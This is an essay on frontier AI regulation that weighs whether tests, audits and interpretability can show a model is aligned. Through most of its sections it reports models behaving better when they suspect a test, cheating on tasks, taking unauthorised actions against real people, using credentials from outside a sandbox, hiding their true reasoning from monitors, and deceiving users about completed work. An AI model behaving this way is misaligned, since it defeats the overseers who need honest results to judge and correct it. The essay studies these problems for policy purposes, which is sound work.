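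Lawsuits deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. If a developer worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is $500 million, a twentieth of the expected damage. It therefore has a financial reason to spend on safety only a small part of what safety would be worth to everyone else.

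Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, since insurers would charge careless developers more. Lorica, who is sceptical of new regulation, doubts in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) that such a market would work, because insurers have little historical data for setting prices. He also asks how anyone would separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the company that deployed it. Owners of American nuclear plants have had to carry accident insurance since 1957, but they still need a licence.

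Lorica prefers to apply existing law in each industry. This works well for tools with a narrow use, but no industry regulator is responsible for a model that misbehaves inside its developer's network. Defensive AI should help against human hackers, but a model that guards another model may share its faults.

Supporters of licensing reply that none of these measures helps if the harm cannot be compensated or reversed. Human extinction would leave no one to sue, and even if an engineered pandemic left survivors and a solvent defendant, no payment would bring back the dead. This is why Anderljung and colleagues describe licensing as the more "anticipatory, preventative" approach, in a passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces.

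Supporters can also argue that waiting would lead to worse regulation. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues that accidents such as Chernobyl frightened governments into making nuclear rules too strict. If that is right, even critics of gatekeeping have a reason to accept a modest check now.

Lyons can answer that a licence prevents irreversible harm only if the regulator can recognise the model that would cause it. Anthropic found the danger in Mythos through its own tests and held the model back, though no one had ordered it to. Supporters of licensing would not want to rely on every developer doing the same, particularly one that was short of money or behind its competitors. But they still need evidence that would let an official tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

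## Whether any evidence can show that a model is aligned

The simplest evidence a developer could offer is a long run of tests in which its model did nothing wrong. Statisticians can calculate how strong this evidence is if the tests are independent of one another and resemble the work the model will later do. AI tests meet neither condition well, so the calculation gives an upper limit on the strength of the evidence.

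### How many clean tests it takes

As in a drug-style trial, a model that passes *n* tests without a failure could still plausibly have a failure rate *p* of up to about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The three comes from taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small.

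To show that a model misbehaves on fewer than one task in a million, a tester needs about three million tests with no misbehavior. A model that barely met that limit would still misbehave about 1,000 times a day if people gave it a billion tasks a day. Showing that it would misbehave less than once a day at that volume would take three billion tests with no misbehavior. If the developer finds a fault along the way and retrains the model, then strictly speaking the count has to start again, because the retrained model is a different one.

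Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered programs that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Running such a program for a billion hours on one computer would take about 114,000 years. They also rejected combining several less reliable programs, because showing that the programs failed independently would require a similarly impossible amount of testing.

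Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an observer starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. If a program has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of lasting another year, but only a 1 in 11 chance of lasting ten more. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that knowing how carefully engineers had built a program adds some confidence, but far too little to establish ultrahigh dependability.

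AI testers have an advantage over aviation engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Running three million one-hour tests would take 10,000 copies less than two weeks. But somebody then has to decide whether the model misbehaved in each test. If the checker catches only half of all misbehaviour, three million apparently clean tests support an upper limit of two misbehaviours per million tests, instead of one.

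Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search overlooked some relevant transcripts and so missed a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

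### Why tests are a poor sample of later use

Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. The four incidents all happened in cybersecurity tests from one outside supplier, where Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet. The overall rate of less than one incident in 100 million transcripts would satisfy almost any regulator, but it doesn't measure how often incidents occur when the model has an opportunity to attack.

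Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a similar test. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two figures cover different models and are not estimates of the same rate, but a rate can be negligible across everything a company's models do and still be about one in five in a particular kind of job.

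The rule of three assumes that testers draw their tests at random from the situations the model will meet. Suppose one in 10,000 of its future tasks is of a kind that no tester thought of. The tests then provide no evidence about those tasks, and the model might misbehave on every one. At a billion tasks a day, it could fail 100,000 times a day, no matter how many tests it has passed.

Large test sets also contain less information than their size suggests. A laboratory that needs three million tests might write 1,000 situations and have a computer produce 3,000 variations of each, but a model that behaves well in one variation will probably behave well in the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of variations per situation and *r* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of only 0.1,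 the three million tests provide about as much information as 10,000 independent ones. They support a limit of roughly 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times weaker than the limit the developer wanted.

Some kinds of work are also hard to reproduce in tests before release. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing Mythos Preview's alignment before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when the company was monitoring internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic had been concerned about long jobs on connected systems, and a day was too short to test many of them.

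### What a pass is worth if the model recognises the test

A regulator can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much a test result should change its estimate of whether a model is aligned. Suppose that 10 per cent of the models developers submit are misaligned, and that an aligned model passes the regulator's test 99 per cent of the time. A misaligned model passes 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, and 99 per cent of the time if it recognises the test and behaves like an aligned model. A pass then lowers the probability that a model is misaligned from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent if misaligned models don't recognise the test, but leaves it at 10 per cent if they do. These numbers are invented, but in general a pass is weaker evidence of alignment when misaligned models can recognise the test and behave like aligned ones.

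In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 900 are aligned and 891 of those pass the test. If none of the 100 misaligned models recognises the test, 20 of them also pass, so 20 of the 911 models that pass are misaligned. A pass therefore lowers the regulator's estimate of the chance that a model is misaligned from 10 per cent to 2.2 per cent.

If 95 of the 100 misaligned models recognise the test, about 95 of them pass. Of the 986 models that pass in total, 9.6 per cent are misaligned. This is almost the same share as before the test, so passing gives the regulator almost no evidence that a model is aligned.

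| Misaligned models that recognise the test | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2.2% |
| Half | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| 95% | 95% | 9.6% |
| All | 99% | 10% |

The last row is the case that leads Cohen and colleagues to say that such tests can never clear a sufficiently capable agent.

Failing the test is still evidence of misalignment. With 95 per cent recognition, about 5 misaligned models and 9 aligned ones fail, so a model that fails has about a 35 per cent chance of being misaligned, up from 10 per cent before the test. A regulator should therefore take a failure seriously, even when passing provides almost no evidence of alignment.

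The test also does little to settle disagreements. If misaligned models recognise the test 95 per cent of the time, someone who believed beforehand that half of all submitted models were misaligned would still put the chance that a passing model is misaligned at 49 per cent.

### Noticing a test and behaving differently

Frontier models now think about being tested very often. In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, the model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did, which the company says makes real-world behaviour harder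 to predict. Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model as low.

Anthropic had already qualified its earlier results in a similar way. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. For another set of audits, Anthropic chose its main examples from transcripts in which the model never mentioned a test, but conceded that this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

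The 96 per cent figure does not belong in the table above, because the table assumes that a misaligned model that recognises the test changes its behaviour to pass. UK AISI's figure counts every run in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, including any in which it then behaved as it would have anyway.

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to compare its behaviour with and without that awareness. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor,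 Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. An inspector who saw only the labelled version would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating nearly fivefold. The results come from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In the UK AISI incident, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code through people unconnected to the test. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and advise testers to count misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even if the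 model thought it was in a simulation.

An improved score is therefore hard to interpret. Pogorelec reported that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. Anthropic may have trained the newer model to behave better, or it may be better at recognising such scenarios. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, after the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about which of these explained the better behaviour of newer models.

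Testers can make models less likely to recognise a test by making it more realistic. UK AISI built an environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and reports that models considered whether they were being tested much less often there than in Petri, the open-source testing tool it was based on. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research during simulated work at an AI laboratory, and separately whether they could tell such scenarios from real use. A regulator should want both results, since the second helps it decide how much weight to give the first.

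### Whether alignment training carries over

A model might behave well in tests because its training gave it good aims, or because its training included situations like the tests. Researchers can tell these two explanations apart by testing the model in situations quite different from those in its training.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained an older Claude model directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas. Its score on that test improved, but its results on separate audits did not. Other training methods generalized better. A model trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost stopped misbehaving on the same test, even though giving advice is very different from facing the dilemma itself. Models also improved when trained on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement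 of how Claude should act and why.

A model's test score is much stronger evidence of alignment if the developer didn't train the model on similar cases, so a regulator needs to know what was in the training data. It should also give more weight to good behaviour in situations far from anything in training. Feakins and colleagues' idea of a safety case for the whole of development would be useful because it covers, among other things, whether the training process rewards deception.

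The same research gives some hope that alignment training can produce more than good test scores. But Kutasov and colleagues could only measure how well the training's effects carried over to other tests, which a newer model might also recognise as tests. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So a developer with a strong commercial reason to say otherwise has conceded that good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

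### Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numerical activity inside it. If researchers could identify a model's aims from that activity, it would matter much less whether the model detected that it was being tested.

Researchers can already detect some relevant things in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary, says Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview thought it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal activity indicated it knew some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it was carrying them out. This would matter to a regulator because a model that breaks a rule knowingly has a different fault from one that misunderstood the rule.

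For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and an AI judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), another LessWrong post, compiles the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, which was 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

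These figures are closer to what a regulator needs than the 96 per cent, because they cover the model's choices as well as its thoughts. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the choices changed. Suspecting a test might have made the model behave better or worse, or it might have led the model to do something harmless, such as remark that the scenario looked artificial.

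Researchers could run an experiment to find out whether a model's good behaviour depends on believing it is in a test. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic has looked for the internal signs of test awareness and studied what happens when researchers suppress them. If the model behaves just as well with the signs suppressed, its good behaviour probably didn't depend on that belief.

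In the example with 1,000 models, suppose this technique reduced the share of misaligned models that recognise the test from 95 to 20 per cent. About 36 of the 100 misaligned models would then pass, and a pass would lower the chance of misalignment from 10 per cent to 3.9 per cent, rather than to 9.6 per cent. That would restore most of the test's value. The calculation assumes that researchers have found all the internal activity that represents the idea of a test and that suppressing it changes nothing else about the model, both of which are hard to show.

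Interpretability is less useful for showing that a model has no hidden aims. Researchers can search for internal patterns they have learned to recognise, but a misaligned aim might take a form they have never seen, or be spread across many patterns that look harmless individually. Finding something bad is therefore good evidence against a model, but finding nothing is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough. Nobody can yet measure how thorough a search of a real frontier model has been.

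The reasoning that many models write out before they act is much easier to read, but it is becoming less informative. According to 凤凰网's account of UK AISI's results, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems without writing any working, including ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. UK AISI also studied cases in which a model had already reasoned about sabotage and went on with it. Mythos Preview's reasoning didn't match how it presented its work in 65 per cent of those cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two earlier Claude models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

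### Putting the evidence together

A developer would combine several kinds of evidence. In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. It gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the training these models received, and the results of its alignment assessment. None of the four alone supports more than "unlikely", so the conclusion of "very unlikely" depends on how well they combine.

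If each of the four reasons cut the odds of misalignment by a factor of three, and the reasons were independent, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 81, and a 10 per cent chance would fall to about 0.14 per cent. If they all depended on the same assumption, such as that a misaligned model would have been detected at some point, the true reduction might be little more than threefold, and the chance would fall only to about 3.6 per cent. The two reactor pumps with a shared cause of failure are an example of the same problem. At least two of Anthropic's reasons seem to share this assumption, since the company also judged its earlier models largely by tests and monitoring.

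For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report argues instead that the expected harm is low. This is a claim about risk, and the model could still be misaligned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of four real cybersecurity incidents, despite a large number of clean tests.

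### What would change people's minds

Successful blind audits should make people less doubtful that evidence could ever show a model is aligned. In a blind audit, one team deliberately trains a model to have a hidden aim, and another team tries to discover what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit in which three of four teams found the hidden aim. The fourth team, which did not find it, could only use the model as a customer would, without access to its parameters or training data. All four teams examined the same model, so the result is little evidence of how often auditors would succeed with others.

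A regulator can calculate how many blind audits it would need. To lower its estimate of the chance that a model is misaligned from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, it needs an audit that misaligned models pass less than about 0.9 per cent of the time, if aligned models still pass 99 per cent of the time. By the rule of three, auditors would have to examine about 340 models with different planted faults, and catch every fault, to show that the audit is this reliable. This would be expensive, but a government or a large company could afford it, particularly if the models are small.

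It would be harder to persuade sceptics that planted faults resemble those that arise by accident. Auditors would have to find some accidental faults too, preferably by predicting from a model's internal workings how it would misbehave in a situation nobody had yet tried. If they did this with each new generation of models, even people who think that lessons from weak systems don't apply to strong ones would have a reason to reconsider.

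People who trust the tests should trust them less if models that pass misbehave noticeably more in real use or when researchers suppress the models' awareness of being tested, or if auditors who know a model has a planted fault cannot find it. Developers could run all these checks now, and a regulator could require them to publish the failures along with the successes.

Yudkowsky would probably still object that none of this tests a model that could take over, and he would be right. To assess such a model, researchers would need a theory, which nobody has, that explains why a training method produces the aims it does and at what level of capability the method will stop working.

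## How far the regulator must rely on the developer's evidence

A regulator could require every kind of test described so far and still see only results the developer had produced. This is normal in other regulated industries. Drug companies run the trials of their own drugs, aircraft makers fly their own test flights, and a reactor's safety analysis comes from the company that wants to run it. Regulators can use this evidence because the law controls how applicants gather it and punishes them for lying about it. Few of those controls apply to AI developers yet.

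### What makes an applicant's evidence usable

A drug company has to send the FDA its plan for a human trial, called a protocol, before it enrols patients. The protocol states how many patients the company will recruit, which outcome it will measure and how it will analyse the results. Without a protocol, the company could measure 20 outcomes and report only the best one. If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of looking good on each outcome, and the outcomes are unrelated, it will look good on at least one about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40).

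After the trial, the company hands over its data on individual patients, so FDA statisticians can redo the analysis. Inspectors visit some of the clinics and compare the data with the patients' medical records. In the early 2000s they caught an Alabama doctor who had enrolled about 400 people in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek and invented some of the data, and she went to prison.

During the trial, the company must also tell the FDA about any serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, within 15 days, or within 7 if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. The NRC has similar rules for reactors. Applicants must give it complete and accurate information, and suppliers must report dangerous defects. The agency also keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant. Anyone who knowingly lies to a federal agency about something important can go to prison for up to five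 years.

Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug trial is hard to hide, because hospitals, funders and outside statisticians take part. An AI developer can test a model overnight on its own computers without anyone else knowing. Some developers may not keep detailed records of their internal tests.

### Why the regulator has to see every test

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) measured how much difference a full record makes. They took the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the medical journals for each trial. Drug Store News breaks down the results in *NEJM report finds negative FDA reviews of antidepressants did not get published*.

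| How the FDA judged the trial | Journals reported the same result | Journals made it look positive | Never published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94 per cent) looked positive. The FDA's files showed that 38 of 74 trials (51 per cent) were positive. The drugs did work better than a placebo, but the published trials exaggerated their effect by about a third.

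The FDA had the full record because companies seeking approval had to submit all their studies. No law required anyone to publish them, as the science journalist Sharon Begley explained. In 2007 Congress began requiring companies to register most trials publicly and post the results.

An AI regulator that saw only the tests a developer chose to submit would be in the same position as the doctor. Suppose a model lies to its user in 10 per cent of runs, and a test consists of 20 runs. The model has about a 12 per cent chance of getting through one test without lying. If the developer repeats the test ten times and submits only the best result, the regulator has about a 73 per cent chance of seeing a perfect score. If the regulator had the records of all 200 runs, it would see about 20 lies.

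This can happen even if the developer is honest. Its engineers might have had a good reason each time they repeated the test, such as having fixed a bug or reworded an unclear instruction.

### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

The 737 MAX was an update of an older aircraft, with larger engines that Boeing mounted further forward. In some manoeuvres the engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to pull it up.

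The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to "authorised representatives", Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. The House Transportation Committee (2020) concluded that these employees had inherent conflicts of interest and that Boeing had concealed crucial information from the FAA.

In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about the change when they agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

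In a Boeing simulator in 2012, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, according to Business Jet Traveler. It also reports that in 2016 an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly. The representative did not tell the FAA about those concerns, and Boeing did not change the design adequately.

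Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. According to Good Morning America, the House committee found that Boeing failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and played down its novelty to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra training.

In October 2018 a MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. FAA staff estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157.

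The House committee's staff reviewed about 600,000 pages of documents, according to Fortune (2020), and blamed both Boeing and the FAA's oversight. The FAA had found that the 737 MAX complied with its standards even though the aircraft was unsafe, as CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes* notes. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. A jury acquitted the only employee who stood trial, a former chief technical pilot.

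In December 2020, Congress required aircraft manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. They must also disclose any failure that they expect, or have concluded, would be hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA approves the company employees who do the work it delegates, and managers may not interfere with them or stop them from talking to the agency. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the review of a critical design feature. The law also strengthened protection for employees who report safety violations.

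An AI law could copy the duty to disclose what the company has concluded almost word for word. A developer would then have to disclose that its safety team had concluded a model was deceptive, even if the model had passed every official test. The late change to MCAS also has a parallel in AI development. Outside evaluators often test an early version of a model, and the developer may train it further or give it new tools before release.

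### What each level of access lets an outsider check

An outside examiner relies less on the developer's account if it can examine the model itself, but how much it can check depends on what the developer provides.

| What the examiner gets | What it can check | What it still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | How the finished product behaves | Whether good behaviour comes from the model or from filters around it |
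| A version without safeguards | The model's dangerous abilities | How the released version tends to behave |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether the model writes about deceiving its testers or underperforming on purpose | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
| The parameters and internal activity | Whether the model behaves differently when researchers suppress its awareness of a test | What the developer rewarded during training |
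| Training records and logs of internal tests | Whether the developer trained the model on similar tests or left out bad results | Anything the developer did not record |

A version of the model without safeguards helps an examiner assess capabilities but can mislead them about alignment. Developers usually make this version by training the model to answer any request, however harmful, so its tendencies may differ from those of the version customers use. Training records and internal logs are probably the most useful evidence about alignment, because they let an examiner judge how far to trust the developer's own test results. Developers also have the most reason to keep these records and logs secret, since competitors could learn from them.

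### Who gets access, and on whose terms

The European Commission can demand any access that a developer's own staff have, but outside testers in the United States and Britain still depend mainly on the developer's consent. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models the government should examine. The government then asks for access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to its first outside partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

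*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in early August that the White House had completed the testing framework. The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how thorough the tests are. A month may be enough to measure hacking ability, but it is a short time to look for misbehaviour that appears only in long tasks.

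CAISI also tests models under voluntary agreements. (By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).) OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, helped CAISI learn how the system was built. After the product's release, CAISI attacked it and found two flaws that seemed useless to an attacker. By combining them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, CAISI took control of the user's session in about half of its attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

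UK AISI had deeper access when it tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse from May to August 2025. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the AI that monitors users. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that UK AISI could test others separately. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met roughly weekly. This was better access than an attacker would have, but OpenAI chose what to provide, and the work concerned misuse rather than alignment. In 2026, UK AISI also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 for misalignment before its release.

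Private evaluators work under contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that some evaluators of GPT-5 received early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards, or the model's written reasoning. All outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI offers to pay them, but payment never depends on the results. OpenAI says its review protects confidential information and checks accuracy, and several evaluators have published critical detail under these terms.

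The contract excerpts that OpenAI has released raise a problem like the one Turner and colleagues described, because they treat an unreleased model's outputs, and an evaluator's work on it, as confidential. If an evaluator finds something alarming and OpenAI cancels the release, the evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval to publish. One excerpt lifts most restrictions after two years, but not those on trade secrets. The public is therefore least likely to see the worst results, unless OpenAI decides to disclose them.

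### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI did disclose a bad result. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the company confirmed on the 28th that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In the company's own tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always report accurately what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

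These are alignment failures, which means OpenAI refused to approve its own model on alignment grounds. It gave up a planned product launch, which is some evidence that its tests can produce unwelcome results and that its managers will act on them.

However, OpenAI has not said how high the bar was or how far the model fell short of it. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". The remark suggests a lower bar for use inside the company, which a regulator that controlled only public releases could not restrict.

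Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the halt. Fazl Barez of Oxford said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He warned that a developer might retrain a model until it did better on the tests that had exposed the problem, without fixing the underlying fault. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

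Barez's warning is a good reason for a regulator to demand the records of cancelled models. Suppose a developer shelves a deceptive model, retrains it and submits the new version, which passes. Without the records, the regulator would see only the passing result and wouldn't know to ask what the developer changed or to run different tests for deception.

OpenAI has partly accepted this. On the day it shelved the model, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its guidelines cover investigations of misalignment incidents. A regulator with a right to read those documents could trace a fault from one model to the next.

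### Two proposals for checking developers' claims

California's SB 53 already contains some of the controls that drug regulators use. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk from using models internally. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, very little for a company with billions in revenue.

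*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, advises California on putting the law into effect. Companies would design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies would check what they say. The report recommends that California build up the organisations that evaluate models, make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It also treats the required detail of safety frameworks as an important choice, since a vague promise is almost impossible to check. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers OpenAI.)

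SB 53 relies on developers to report on their own models, which is realistic because they have the expertise. The law was meant to generate evidence for later laws, and the Carnegie group calls it a first step. But the state may receive polished summaries without the raw results it would need to question them. A regulator that had to approve models would need much more evidence than SB 53 provides.

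The Federation of American Scientists objects that, in the federal tests, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for choosing models and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors of the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

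The research centres would be a sensible source of second opinions on hacking tests, and a licensing authority could also use them for other tests. But under the proposal they would mainly check the government's work. Those checks would not show whether a developer had left out its own bad results, and the executive order's tests do not cover alignment.

### Which drug-trial safeguards could be copied now

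Governments could introduce several of these controls without any advance in alignment research. For example, a developer could register its most important tests before running them. It would record a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters to identify the exact version, along with the planned number of runs, the scoring method and what would count as a failure. If the developer then repeated a test until it got a good result, or changed the pass mark, there would be a record.

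Registering every test would be impractical, because engineers run huge numbers of small tests while they work, and a burdensome rule might lead them to run fewer. Drug regulation strikes a workable compromise by letting companies experiment freely with molecules in the laboratory but requiring permission for every human trial. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to register only the tests they intend to rely on and to keep records of the rest. Inspectors could compare those records with the logs of the developers' computing clusters to look for missing tests, although they could easily overlook a small one.

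Developers could also hand over complete transcripts instead of scores, and an inspector would need to check only a random sample. If a developer had scored 5 per cent of its transcripts wrongly, checking 60 would give the inspector about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). The inspector could also rerun some of the tests on the registered model, which would cost far less than repeating a drug trial.

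A duty to report alarming results within days would need a definition of "alarming", but lawmakers could start with the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, which were deception about completed work and actions the user had not authorised. The American law against lying to federal agencies probably already covers what developers tell CAISI, even in voluntary tests. It does not require them to report bad results unasked, so a licensing law would have to add that duty.

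The independence of the people who collect the data would be harder to copy. Most drug trials take place in hospitals and clinics, where doctors who don't work for the drug company examine the patients and keep their own records. AI developers train and test their models before release almost entirely on computers they own or rent, and their own employees write the logs. The government evaluators that the SAFE draft would place inside each company could do some of the doctors' job if they could watch tests as they ran and knew enough to notice when something was missing.

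## Whether the regulator has the people, tools and time

Government evaluators working inside a developer would learn little if there were too few of them, or if they knew much less about the models than the engineers they were checking. Drug and nuclear regulators built their staffs over decades, whereas the public bodies that test frontier models are a few years old, and the American one is very small.

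### Staff and money

| Body | Staff | Yearly funding | Time for a review |
|---|---|---|---|
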